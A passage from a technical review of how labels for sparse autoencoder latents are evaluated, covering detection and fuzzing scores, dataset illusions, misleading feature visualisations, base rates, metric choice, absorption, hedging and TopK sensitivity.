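- In fuzzing, it reads passages in which some tokens are marked, and decides whether the marks are on tokens that activate the latent.

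Suppose a latent fires on "stop" only when the word means a bus stop, but its label is "the word 'stop'". The label is too broad, but it will score very well on fuzzing because the correct marks are all on "stop" and the incorrect ones are mostly on other words. It will score worse on detection if the passages that don't activate the latent include other uses of "stop", but a random sample may contain hardly any. Simulation has the same weakness. The research group EleutherAI points out that a simulator could mark "stop" in every context and still get a high correlation.

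A latent whose label scores low can still have a function. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes Gemma 2 9B produce words about reputation but follows no simple pattern in the input. Its label scored only 0.6 on detection, so they also score labels by intervening on the model.

### What the strongest examples leave out

Labels often come from the passages that activate a latent most strongly. Paulo and colleagues found that such labels tend to be short, specific and accurate for those passages, but miss much of what the latent does at lower activation strengths. Sampling passages evenly from all strengths can make the label too broad to be useful.

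*SAEExplainer* (2026), which trains a model to write better labels, gives two examples of labels that are too broad. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE latents, described one latent as responding to web development instructions. It actually responds to code in the Dart programming language, and texts written to fit the public label did not activate it at all. An existing method labelled another latent "third-person singular verbs", although it fires on the word "Hates" in film titles. Every example the labelling model was given would have fitted that label, because "hates" is a third-person singular verb. The mistake shows only in texts that fit the label but don't activate the latent.

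The examples also depend on the dataset. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) gives the clearest early demonstration. It looks at the ten sentences from a dataset that most strongly activated a given neuron in the last layer of BERT, an early language model. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and reported an event, and those from novels described someone taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Anyone using only one of these datasets would have had a convincing label, but the label would have been different for each dataset.

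To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues had two annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing how the sentences had been chosen. The sentences came from four datasets.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Strongest for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Chosen at random | 29 | 14% |

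Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this partly by the geometry of BERT's activations. Similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction will resemble one another. The datasets also occupy different regions of the space, so the kind of sentence found furthest along a direction differs between datasets.

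If random directions, chosen without reference to the model's features, produce coherent top examples as often as neurons do, coherence is no evidence that a neuron is special. The study covered only 25 neurons and no SAE latents, which may be more consistent across datasets. Labels for both should still predict firing on datasets other than the ones they came from.

### Images that maximise a unit

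In vision, researchers can look at the dataset images that activate a unit most strongly, but they can also generate an image to activate it as strongly as possible, called a feature visualisation. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) showed that these generated images can be completely unrelated to how the unit responds to ordinary photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues first built a network whose feature visualisations are misleading. They added a small classifier to Inception-V1, an image recognition network, to tell natural images from the artificial ones produced during visualisation. A new unit copies a unit that responds to feathers when the image is classified as natural, and one that responds to doughnuts when it is classified as artificial. The new unit therefore detects feathers in photographs, but its visualisation shows a doughnut. When they manipulated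 the visualisations of the whole last layer in this way, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent.

Ordinary networks contain no such trap, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmodified Inception-V1. They generated an image for each class, such as "cat", and compared its activations in earlier layers with those of photographs. Through the first two thirds of the network, the generated cat's activations were about as similar to those of cat photographs as the activations of photographs of other things were. The generated images strongly activate the right output, but the earlier layers process them differently from photographs of the same class.

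Geirhos and colleagues also proved that, for most kinds of function, knowing where the maximum and minimum lie is not enough to predict the values in between, even if the function only ever increases with each of its inputs. A unit that peaks on a particular cat photograph might respond to all cats, to orange fur, or only to that photograph. The proof applies to the idea that the strongest response alone is enough to identify a unit's meaning, but it doesn't apply directly to labels based on dozens of natural passages, which give more information than a single maximum.

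### Ninety per cent accuracy on a rare latent

Latents fire rarely, but detection tests often include a much higher share of firing texts than a normal sample would. Using a larger sample of firing passages does not solve this problem. Suppose that a judge using a label correctly classifies 90 per cent of the firing texts and 90 per cent of the non-firing texts in a balanced test. If the latent fires on 1 ordinary text in 1,000, then at the same accuracy, the judge would pick out 90 of the 100 firing texts in a sample of 100,000, but also 9,990 of the 99,900 others. The latent would fire on fewer than 1 per cent of the texts the judge picked out.

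| | Latent fires | Latent doesn't fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge predicts firing | 90 | 9,990 | 10,080 |
| Judge predicts no firing | 10 | 89,910 | 89,920 |

The latent fires on only 90 of the 10,080 texts that the judge picks out, or about 0.9 per cent. In general, if *r* is the share of texts on which the latent fires, *h* the share of firing texts that the judge picks out, and *f* the share of other texts that the judge picks out, the share of correct picks is

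*hr* / (*hr* + *f*(1 − *r*))

For half the picks to be correct, *f* would have to fall from 10 per cent to about 0.09 per cent, which would raise accuracy on the balanced test from 90 to about 95 per cent. A five-point difference in test accuracy can therefore mean the difference between one correct pick in a hundred and one in two. Many latents activate even less often. According to Paulo and colleagues, a typical SAE latent activates in less than 0.01 per cent of contexts. At that rate, with *f* still at 10 per cent, fewer than one in a thousand of the judge's picks would be correct.

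Small tests can't measure *f* precisely enough to tell. If a test has 20 texts that don't activate the latent, and the judge rejects all of them, the true value of *f* could still be as high as 14 per cent (the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence).

Some of the false alarms may come from the judge's mistakes rather than a bad label. They also matter less to someone who only wants to know what the latent responds to when it fires, but they matter a great deal if "harmful request" is meant to imply that the latent detects harmful requests, because a low share of correct picks means the latent misses most texts that fit its label.

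*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) points out that testing on ordinary text, without adding firing examples, creates the opposite problem. If a latent fires on 1 in 1,000 texts, a random sample of 50 has a 95 per cent chance of containing none that activate it. A judge who always answers "doesn't fire" would then get a perfect score with any label. It is better to measure *h* on firing texts and *f* on a large random sample, then combine them with the formula above. Showing that *f* is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 texts with no false alarms.

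### Which metrics can detect a wrong label?

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (*Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, 2025) tested 18 metrics for comparing a label with a unit's activations. For units whose concept they knew or could match well, they introduced two kinds of error into the record of which inputs had the concept. In the missing-labels test, they marked the concept as absent from a random half of the inputs that had it, which imitates a label that is too narrow. In the extra-labels test, they marked it as present in random other inputs until twice as many were marked, which imitates a label that is too broad. A metric passed if its score dropped noticeably for more than 90 per cent of units in both tests, on real units and on simulated ones that matched their concept perfectly.

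The table gives results for real units in image and language models, using this report's terms. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the label as a prediction of the activation, so they use "recall" for what this report calls precision, and "precision" for what it calls sensitivity.

| Metric | Score drops when half the labels are missing | Score drops when labels are doubled | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
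| Precision | 99% of units | 0% | No |
| Sensitivity | 46% | 100% | No |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | No |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | No |
| AUC | 95% | 59% | No |
| Difference between averages | 60% | 99% | No |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 88% | 60% | No |
| Correlation, ordinary sample | 99% | 100% | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | Yes |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | Yes |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | Yes |
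| Intersection over union | 94% | 100% | Yes |

F1 combines precision and sensitivity, and is low if either is low. Intersection over union is the number of inputs where the concept is present and the feature fires, divided by the number where at least one of these is true. AUC and AUPRC both summarise performance over all firing thresholds, but AUPRC uses precision and sensitivity, which makes it more informative about rare events.

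Showing people a unit's strongest inputs and asking whether the label fits measures only precision, so it cannot reveal that a label is too broad. If a unit fires only on dogs and cats, for example, every input that activates it also fits the label "animal". A balanced detection test measures balanced accuracy, which barely penalises false positives when a unit rarely fires. Suppose a unit fires on 1 input in 1,000, and a perfect label is broadened to cover twice as many inputs by adding random ones. Balanced accuracy falls only from 1 to 0.9995, while F1 falls from 1 to 0.67. Sparse probing chooses latents by the difference between their average activations on inputs with and without the label, a measure that instead favours labels that are too narrow.

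Correlation passes on an ordinary sample but not on a top-and-random sample, which mixes a unit's strongest inputs with random ones. Bills and colleagues used a top-and-random sample in their simulation test. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains why even the most confident GPT-4 labels for GPT-2 neurons had high error rates when Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested them in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*.

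For the "harmful request" latent with a precision of 0.95 and a sensitivity of 0.19, F1 is 0.32, intersection over union is 0.19 and the correlation is 0.42. All three show that the label matches the latent's activations poorly, which precision alone would not.

Passing both tests is a minimum requirement. Oikarinen and colleagues also checked how well each metric ranks correct labels above incorrect ones, using units with a known concept, such as those in an image classifier's output layer. Ordinary correlation scored highest, at 0.88 out of 1, followed by cosine similarity at 0.87. Correlation on a top-and-random sample scored 0.66. Cosine similarity depends strongly on a unit's average activation, so ordinary correlation seems the safer choice.

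### Does the label predict how strongly the latent fires?

Most of these tests measure only whether a label predicts that a latent fires, not how strongly. A label could therefore score well even if it described the latent's weak activations and not its strong ones. Zhang and Wang propose a test called Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation, or DAME. They divide texts into low, medium and high groups by how strongly each text activates a latent. They then give a language model the label and one text from each group, and it ranks the three texts by expected activation. The score is the share of rankings that are entirely correct, which would average one in six by guessing.

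Zhang and Wang checked the DAME test on 80 artificial features by comparing each correct label with one that swapped the medium and high activations. DAME scored the correct label higher for all 80. A test based on predicting the activation on a fixed scale did so for 67, and tests based only on predicting whether the feature fires did so for at most 22.

They then applied DAME to more than 28,000 latents from over 600 SAEs and grouped the latents by dominance, which is a latent's average share of the total activation in its SAE. The most dominant quarter had an average score of 61.8 per cent, against 64.1 per cent for the rest. The gap is small, and two of the seven SAE designs did not show it. It still suggests that an average over all latents slightly overstates label quality for the latents that contribute most to an SAE's reconstructions.

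An accurate label can get a low DAME score if the latent represents something that is either present or absent, such as whether a text is in French. Differences in how strongly such a latent activates may mean nothing, and even a perfect label won't predict them. DAME also shows the three groups equally often, so, like a balanced detection test, it does not measure how often texts fit the label without activating the latent.

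### Scoring without a written label

A label may fail because the latent has no clear pattern or because the language model described a clear pattern badly. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* separates these possibilities by leaving out the label. In its main test, a judge sees five short passages and has to find the intruder, the one that does not activate the latent. The intruder activates other latents, and the remaining four passages activate this one at a similar strength.

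Two researchers tried this themselves on 56 latents from SAEs trained on SmolLM2, a very small language model with 135 million parameters. They found the intruder 65 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for guessing. They scored over 80 per cent on a third of the latents and below 30 per cent on one in seven. Scores from the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs, although the latents were generally easier for people to interpret than for the model.

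A variant tests whether a latent's meaning changes with how strongly it activates. All five passages activate the latent, but one does so more strongly or more weakly than the others. If the latent responded to a single concept that is either present or absent, picking out that passage would be guesswork. Llama 3.1 70B found a weak example among four strong ones 51 per cent of the time, so the weak activations of many latents must differ recognisably from the strong ones. It found a strong example among four weak ones only 13 per cent of the time, which is worse than the 20 per cent expected from guessing. This may be because weak examples differ so much from one another that the strong one doesn't stand out.

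These tests can show that a latent's examples have something in common, but not what it is. A latent that fires on "Hates" in film titles would do very well, and labeling it "third-person singular verbs" would not change the result.

### Scoring against concepts that people have marked

Human annotations make it possible to start from the concept instead. Klotz and colleagues, whose work on image models came up earlier, search an SAE for latents that match each attribute people have marked in a set of photographs, such as a striped belly on a bird. A single latent may cover only part of an attribute, so they build a group:

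1. Choose the latent that best matches the images with the attribute, giving more weight to precision than to sensitivity.
2. Set aside the images that this latent covers.
3. Choose the latent that best matches the images that remain, and repeat.
4. Stop when another latent no longer improves the F1 of the group, which counts as active if any of its members fires.

A group of latents can represent a concept reasonably well even if the label fits none of them individually. For example, the "harmful request" latent alone has an F1 of 0.32. If a second latent fires on 150 of the harmful prompts that the first one misses, and on 10 additional harmless ones, the pair has an F1 of 0.64.

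A search through thousands of latents will turn up some good matches by luck, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the score that an untrained SAE gets in the same search. They also check the matches on the pairs of synthetic images mentioned earlier. The group for stripes should switch on if the second image adds stripes and switch off if it removes them. Larger SAEs matched the annotations better but could do worse on these pairs. In photographs, a latent can match an attribute by responding to something that usually accompanies it, such as a background, whereas in the pairs only the attribute changes.

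The choice of test matters a great deal. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), another study of SAEs for image models, found that standard interpretability metrics did not correlate with one another or with an auto-interpretability score that agreed with human judgements in a user study.

### When two labels fit the same examples

A latent may fire on a word or format that usually accompanies a concept rather than on the concept itself. Suppose it fires on the word "wait", which language models often write when they check their own reasoning. If "wait" nearly always occurs in reasoning in the sample, the labels "reasoning" and "the word 'wait'" will get almost the same score from any of these metrics. More examples of the same kind won't distinguish them. The test needs texts that fit only one label, such as reasoning without "wait" and a recipe with it.

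Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, ran such a test on six open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. They first looked for "reasoning features" in the usual way, by finding latents that fire more strongly on worked solutions than on general web text. They scored each latent by Cohen's *d*, the difference between its average activations on the two kinds of text divided by the typical spread of those activations, and kept the 100 highest-scoring latents for each of 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset. In the main experiments, the average *d* of these latents was between 0.68 and 1.04, so they separated the two kinds of text fairly well.

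An SAE may capture the word better than the reasoning because reasoning can take many forms, so its effect on the activations may be spread over many directions, while the effect of "wait" is always much the same. Ma and colleagues show mathematically that a sparsity penalty keeps the concentrated part and removes most of the spread-out part. Suppose that each part has a total strength of 1, with the word's effect along one direction and the reasoning's effect spread over 100, at about 0.1 on each. If the penalty subtracts 0.2 from every activation and sets anything below zero to zero, the word keeps a strength of 0.8. Nearly all the activations for reasoning vanish, leaving about 1 per cent of its original energy (the sum of the squared strengths). The calculation shows why the problem could arise, but it assumes a perfect dictionary and leaves out how SAEs learn, so it can't establish how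 often the problem occurs.

Ma and colleagues inserted a few of each latent's most activating words into passages of ordinary web text. They did this in several ways, including adding three single words, a short phrase, or a word together with the words that usually precede it. Between 45 and 90 per cent of the latents in each combination became significantly more active.

The upper end of this range includes small effects. A latent counted as sensitive to words if inserting them raised its activation by at least 0.2 on the *d* scale. Only the most effective way of inserting the words was considered, which favours a positive result. With the stricter threshold of 0.8, between 23 and 66 of the 100 latents qualified in the main experiments. Even so, in most settings, inserting a few words was enough to raise the activation of a large share of the supposed reasoning latents.

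Ma and colleagues then examined 248 of the latents that individual words did not activate. For each, Gemini 3 Pro proposed a pattern that might be activating the latent and wrote two kinds of counterexample. The first was text that contained the pattern but no reasoning, which counted if its activation exceeded half the latent's maximum on the original reasoning texts. The second was a paraphrase that kept the reasoning but changed the wording, which counted if its activation fell below 5 per cent of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three of each kind.

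None of the 248 latents qualified as a genuine reasoning feature, and Gemini classified 236 of them with high confidence as responding to something else. Many responded to phrases that introduce a plan, such as "Let's break down", or to the formal style of a textbook problem, as in "We are given".

This is strong evidence against the label "reasoning" for these latents, but the standard was very demanding. A model with ten attempts could probably find exceptions to most labels, including useful ones. For example, the apostrophe latent described earlier doesn't fire on the apostrophes in words like "we'll", so a model could easily find missed cases, although false alarms at more than half the latent's maximum would be harder to find. The results also concern only single latents. Ma and colleagues accept that a latent could respond both to a phrase and to some aspect of reasoning, or that the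 models might represent reasoning across many latents.

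## Does the feature fire whenever the concept is present?

Examples of a latent's firings can show its precision but not its sensitivity. Researchers collect these examples by searching text for places where the latent is active, which excludes inputs that contain the concept but leave the latent at zero. Reading more examples of the "harmful request" latent firing would therefore never reveal the 405 harmful prompts it misses.

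To find misses, researchers have to choose inputs without using the latent's activations. Klotz and colleagues did this with attributes that people had marked in photographs, but few concepts have such annotations. Another way is to pick or write new texts based on the latent's label, but then a failure to fire can mean either that the latent missed the concept or that the label is wrong. For example, the latent for Dart code was working correctly when it failed to fire on texts about web development, which were based on an incorrect label.

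### New texts that resemble the old ones

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* tests latents without using labels. For each latent, the researchers gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 short passages in which the latent fired, including the ten where it fired most strongly. They asked for new passages that share whatever the examples have in common and vary as much as the examples do. A latent's sensitivity is the share of ten new passages on which it fires. In early trials, adding an automatically generated label to the prompt made the new passages less likely to activate the latent, apparently because many labels were too general.

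The main experiment used an SAE with about a million latents, trained on the small open model Gemma 2 2B. The researchers sampled 10,000 latents and kept the 2,061 that passed two filters. The first removed latents that fired too rarely to supply 15 passages from 2 million tokens of text. The second removed latents that fired on fewer than 90 per cent of their own passages when tested on the passages alone. This was necessary because each passage included only ten tokens on either side of the original firing, and many latents did not fire without the rest of the text.

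Most of the remaining latents scored well. But of the 1,347 with an auto-interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6 per cent) fired on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 fired on no more than a fifth. These rates are rough, because each latent was tested on only ten passages. A latent that fires on 70 per cent of such texts would fire on five or fewer of the ten about 15 per cent of the time, but for one that fires on 90 per cent, the chance is only about 1 in 600. Few of the 82 can therefore be highly sensitive latents that missed by chance. Eight well-labelled latents fired on none of their new passages. Three of these may have failed because the passages opened with the words meant to activate the latent, which left it no earlier context.

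The new passages might also have been poor imitations. To check, human annotators compared 102 texts with real examples for the same latent, without knowing where each text came from. They looked only at latents with high auto-interpretability scores.

| Source of the text | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Real example that activates the latent | 24 | 83% "indistinguishable" |
| New text that fails to activate it | 62 | 79% "indistinguishable" |
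| New text written for a different latent | 16 | All "weakly related" or "unrelated" |

The misses therefore usually look like good examples to a person. The comparison is rough, since each text in the first row counts for four percentage points, and the model may also respond to differences that people overlook. But it is hard to attribute most of the misses to bad imitation.

The filters are a bigger limit on how far the 6 per cent figure generalises, because they removed four latents in five, and those latents may well be less sensitive. In 112 smaller SAEs, removing latents that failed on their own shortened examples raised average sensitivity from 0.83 to 0.98. Part of that rise may come from removing latents that failed only because they depend on text more than ten tokens back, which the shortened examples leave out.

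The test can also overstate how reliably a latent fires on the concept in its label. Suppose that the "harmful request" latent fires only on requests about weapons. All 15 examples would then be about weapons, and so would the new passages, so the latent could score 100 per cent while missing four in five harmful requests. A high score supports the claim that a latent fires reliably on text like its examples, which is weaker than the claim that it fires on every instance of the concept. A low score is evidence against both claims.

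Average sensitivity also fell as SAEs grew, from between 0.92 and 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 latents to between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million. The decline appeared in all seven SAE designs tested, and it persisted when the researchers adjusted for how often the latents fire. The filter removed 51 per cent of latents from the smaller SAEs and 79 per cent from the largest, so if the excluded latents are less sensitive, the true gap is wider. The auto-interpretability score was a poor predictor of sensitivity, with a correlation of only 0.24 across the 2,061 latents.

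### Absorption

Some misses follow directly from the way SAEs are trained. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied these misses using spelling, because anyone can check a word's first letter. They prompted Gemma-2-2B for the first letter of single words and looked for SAE latents that fire on words starting with a given letter. One latent fires on most words that begin with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but not on "short". A second latent, which responds to variants of "short", fires there instead.

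This arrangement lowers the training loss. Let *s* be the direction for "begins with S" and *w* the direction for the word "short", both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. The activation for "short" is then *s* + *w*, while activations for other words that begin with S contain *s* but not *w*. The table compares two ways to reconstruct both kinds of activation with two latents.

| | Separate latents | Absorption |
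|---|---|---|
| General latent responds to | *s* | *s* − *w* |
| General latent writes | *s* | *s* |
| Specific latent responds to | *w* | *w* |
| Specific latent writes | *w* | *w* + *s* |
| Activations on another S word | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Activations on "short" | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Reconstruction of "short" | *s* + *w* | *s* + *w* |

In the right-hand column, *w* cancels *s* in the general latent's encoder, so the general latent does not fire on "short". The specific latent writes both directions instead, so the reconstruction is just as good with one active latent as with two.

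Training could reach this solution gradually. Let the general latent respond to *s* − *δw* and the specific latent write *w* + *δs*, where *δ* runs from 0 (separate latents) to 1 (full absorption). On "short", the activations are 1 − *δ* and 1, and the reconstruction is

(1 − *δ*)*s* + (*w* + *δs*) = *s* + *w*

for every value of *δ*. If "short" makes up a share *p* of all tokens and other S words a share *q*, the average sparsity penalty, leaving out the constant *λ*, is

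*p*(2 − *δ*) + *q*

Increasing *δ* keeps lowering the loss until the general latent stops firing on "short". This calculation leaves out the fixed length of the decoder columns. With that constraint, the specific latent has to fire at √2 under full absorption, because *w* + *s* is longer than *w*, but the penalty on "short" still falls from 2 to 1.41.

Chanin and colleagues turned this argument into a proof that absorption lowers the loss for weights of this form, and trained small SAEs on artificial data to test for it. When four features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only alongside a more general one, the general feature's latent stopped firing whenever the specific feature was present. If the general feature varied in strength, its latent often still fired in these cases, but at 0.22 instead of the correct value of 1, which counts as a miss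 only if the threshold for firing is higher than that.

The reconstruction still contains the information about the letter. When Chanin and colleagues ablated the "short" latent, the model's preference for the correct letter fell far more than when they ablated any other latent. The effect disappeared once they removed the "begins with S" direction from the latent's output. That direction is only a small part of the output, but the latent fires about five times as strongly on "short" as the general latent does elsewhere, so the two latents contribute similar amounts of it.

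A latent for harmful requests could fail in the same way. If the SAE has a separate latent for a particular poison, the general latent may fire on requests about every danger except that one. The examples that activate the general latent would not reveal this gap. The reduction in the loss is proportional to *p*, so training favors this failure most for specific concepts that occur often.

### When a concept splits completely

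In absorption, specific latents fire in place of the general latent on some of its inputs, but they can also replace it on all of them. For example, every word that begins with L has either a capital or a small L. If one latent writes the letter and two others write the case, two latents must fire for each word. If two latents each write the letter and one of the cases, only one must fire, and a general latent for L would be redundant.

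Chanin and colleagues found an example of feature splitting in one of their SAEs, where two latents split the concept "begins with L" between them. One fires on words that start with a capital L, and the other on words that start with a lowercase l. Each has poor sensitivity for the concept on its own, but together they cover it. To detect splits, the researchers added latents one at a time to a sparse probe and counted a new latent as part of the concept if it raised the probe's F1 score by more than 0.03.

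Splitting hinders interpretation much less than absorption does. A researcher who finds the capital-letter latent can guess that a second one exists and look for it. The exceptions that absorption creates are harder to guess, so the researcher has to test the latent word by word to find them.

### How often does absorption happen?

To measure absorption, Chanin and colleagues first find all the latents that a concept has split into. They look for words on which none of these latents fires but a linear probe trained on the model's activations correctly identifies the word's first letter. Then they estimate how much each remaining latent contributes to the model's answer. A word counts as absorbed if one latent contributes much more than any other and its direction partly aligns with the probe's. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe gets right.

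Every SAE in the original study showed some absorption, including those for Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 2 billion parameters. Wider and sparser SAEs showed more. In a later replication on Gemma-2-2B, the absorption rate fell from 12.7 per cent at an L0 of 22 to 1 per cent at an L0 of 445. Choosing an SAE with a high L0 doesn't solve the wider problem of inaccurate latents, though. In the original study, no latent matched the probe. Latents in SAEs with a low L0 tended to have high precision and low sensitivity, and those in SAEs with a high L0 tended to have the reverse.

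The blogger kubadvorak reports the replication in *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?* and also questions a newer version of the measure. The original version relies on ablation, which stops working in later layers of Gemma-2-2B because the model has by then copied the letter to another position. The newer version, which SAEBench uses, instead checks whether a single latent outside the main group supplies most of the activation's component along the concept's direction.

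Both versions had been used on spelling before kubadvorak tried them on whether a word begins with a capital letter. The newer version found a dominant latent for 12 per cent of 130 words, compared with 3 per cent for a random direction. The original version found none among 727 words in Gemma-2-2B and none among 273 in Gemma-2-9B. Gemma-2-9B could do the task with 91 per cent accuracy, and the original version did detect absorption in spelling at the same layer.

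One possible explanation is that the SAE spreads capitalisation over several latents. The largest could then dominate the projection without the model depending on it alone. But the evidence is thin because it comes from an unreviewed post about one well-sampled property, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals for the 12 and 3 per cent figures overlap slightly. The zeros also don't show that the latents for capitalisation are sensitive, because the original measure ignores cases where several latents act together or the general latent fires weakly. Chanin and colleagues therefore expect its figures to be too low.

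### Hedging in narrow autoencoders

Absorption gets worse as SAEs grow, but an SAE with too few latents has a different problem. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) traces this problem to the reconstruction term of the loss.

Suppose that an SAE has only one latent for *s* and *w*. A quarter of all inputs contain *s*, and a fifth of those also contain *w*, so 20 per cent contain *s* alone and 5 per cent contain both. The latent could represent *s* perfectly and ignore *w*. Alternatively, its direction could tilt from *s* towards *w* by an angle *θ*. An input with *s* alone then leaves a squared error of sin²*θ*. An input with both has a squared length of 2, of which the latent reconstructs (cos *θ* + sin *θ*)², leaving 1 − sin 2*θ*. The average error is

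0.20 sin²*θ* + 0.05(1 − sin 2*θ*)

With no tilt, this is 0.050. It reaches its lowest value, 0.038, at an angle of about 13 degrees, where the latent's direction contains roughly a quarter as much *w* as *s*. This calculation omits the SAE's biases, but the SAE that Chanin and colleagues trained on the same mixture ended up with about the same ratio. The loss is lower when the latent represents two concepts imperfectly than when it represents one of them well, which they call hedging. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help, because the latent fires on the same inputs with or without the tilt.

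How the tilt affects detection depends on how the concepts are related. If *w* can occur without *s*, a latent that tilts towards *w* may fire when only *w* is present, which lowers its precision. If the two concepts seldom occur together, the best tilt is away from *w*. The latent then responds less strongly to *s* when *w* is also present, and if the response is weak enough, it misses *s*.

To look for hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If old latents had been carrying parts of the missing concepts, their directions should shift more along those of the new latents than along random directions. This happened at every width they tested on Gemma-2-2B, from 128 latents to 65,536, and the effect was much stronger at 4,096 and below. In one case, they added a single latent, and it came to respond to style sheets in web pages.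 The old latent that changed most along the new direction responds to "rel", an attribute that links style sheets and other files to a page.

Matryoshka SAEs were designed partly to reduce absorption, but hedging limits how well they work. Their smaller groups of latents have to reconstruct the activations alone, so reconstruction error rises when a general latent fails to fire. But each small group is also a narrow SAE, which leads to hedging. Since absorption subtracts specific directions from a general latent's encoder and hedging adds them, Chanin and colleagues tried to make the two cancel by giving each smaller group about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. On Gemma-2-2B, this did better than both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs on three tests, including sparse probing, though larger weights did better on another test. Different concepts need different balances, so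 a single setting is unlikely to remove both problems.

### A fixed number of active latents

Misses can also come from competition between unrelated latents. A TopK SAE scores all its latents on each input, keeps the *k* highest scores and sets the rest, along with any negative scores, to zero. If *k* is 2 and three latents score 5.0, 3.1 and 3.0, a slight change of wording that lowers the second score to 2.9 switches that latent off, even though the evidence for its concept has barely changed.

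In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often latents that fire on a text also fire on a paraphrase of it. They had GPT-4o paraphrase short texts and checked by hand that the meaning was the same. Most of the experiments used GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Common latents, active on at least half of all activations, nearly always fired on the paraphrase too, but rare ones, active on 0.5 to 5 per cent, did so less reliably.

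To find the cause, Huang and colleagues trained SAEs with every combination of three widths and three values of *k*. The value of *k* affected the sensitivity of rare latents much more than width did. Their average sensitivity was 0.575, 0.589 and 0.570 at widths of 3,072, 6,144 and 12,288 latents.

| Latents kept (*k*) | Average sensitivity of rare latents | Texts with almost no gap at the cutoff |
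|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.591 | 27% |
| 128 | 0.497 | 54% |

The last column counts texts where the lowest score kept and the highest score rejected differ by less than 0.01. As *k* grows, the cutoff moves down to where scores are close together, and small changes reorder them. In the paraphrase, 94 per cent of the firings closest to the cutoff disappeared, compared with 0.6 per cent of those furthest above it. Reconstruction improved as *k* grew, so someone choosing *k* by reconstruction error would pick the least stable setting.

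Keeping more latents makes them less reliable, perhaps partly because a larger *k* admits weak firings that a smaller one would have excluded, and these are the easiest to lose. The table therefore shows that an average firing of a rare latent means less when *k* is 128, not that a latent with strong evidence for its concept is more likely to be missed.

These results seem to conflict with those from *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, where wider SAEs were less sensitive and SAEs with more active latents were more sensitive. Differences in method may contribute to the conflict. The earlier study generated similar texts instead of paraphrases, and its large SAEs give each latent its own threshold instead of a shared limit. Huang and colleagues also averaged the model's activations over each text before applying the SAE, which they had trained to reconstruct single tokens,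 so their rates may not apply to ordinary use. A paraphrase can also remove what a rare latent legitimately responds to, such as a particular word.

Huang and colleagues also tried to repair the problem during training. Simply forcing a wider gap at the cutoff halved the share of crowded texts but quadrupled the reconstruction error, and rare latents became less sensitive. A more targeted penalty worked better. For each latent *i* that fires on a text, it looks at the latent's score *a*ᵢ on the paraphrase and adds

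max(0, *γ* − (*a*ᵢ − *B*))

to the loss, multiplied by a constant. *B* summarises the scores of the eight latents just below the cutoff on the paraphrase, and *γ* is a small margin. The penalty is zero as long as the latent stays clearly above those competitors.

The penalty raised average sensitivity for rare latents in GPT-2 from 0.467 to 0.555 on paraphrases of 856 texts not used to choose the method, with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. Rare latents still failed to fire on more than four in ten of these paraphrases, on average. The penalty added 1.7 percentage points on Qwen2.5-1.5B, where sensitivity was already 0.929, and made no real difference on Gemma-2-9B (a fall of 0.8 points). Huang and colleagues leave open whether the more stable latents are also easier to interpret.

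### Do latents still work on a different kind of text?

Paraphrasing a text keeps its subject and language the same, but a latent used as a detector should also work when these change, and when the concept appears in forms that the original examples did not include. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested this as part of a larger comparison between SAE latents and ordinary probes.

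They gathered 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, from spotting front-page headlines to judging logical entailment, and used Gemma-2-9B for the main experiments. The main ordinary probe, logistic regression, takes a weighted sum of the model's activations at the last token. An SAE probe does the same with a small set of latents, chosen, as in sparse probing, by how much their average activation differs between the two classes. Each SAE probe could use up to 128 latents, so it could still detect a concept that was split across several of them.

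Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether practitioners would get better results by adding SAE probes to their existing methods. For each task, they picked whichever of five ordinary methods did best on validation data, then repeated the choice with SAE probes included. This avoided choosing the best SAE after seeing the test results. An SAE probe was the best choice on 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. Adding them made no meaningful difference on average when training examples were few or one answer was much more common than the other. When some training labels were wrong, an SAE probe did no better than logistic regression in a direct comparison.

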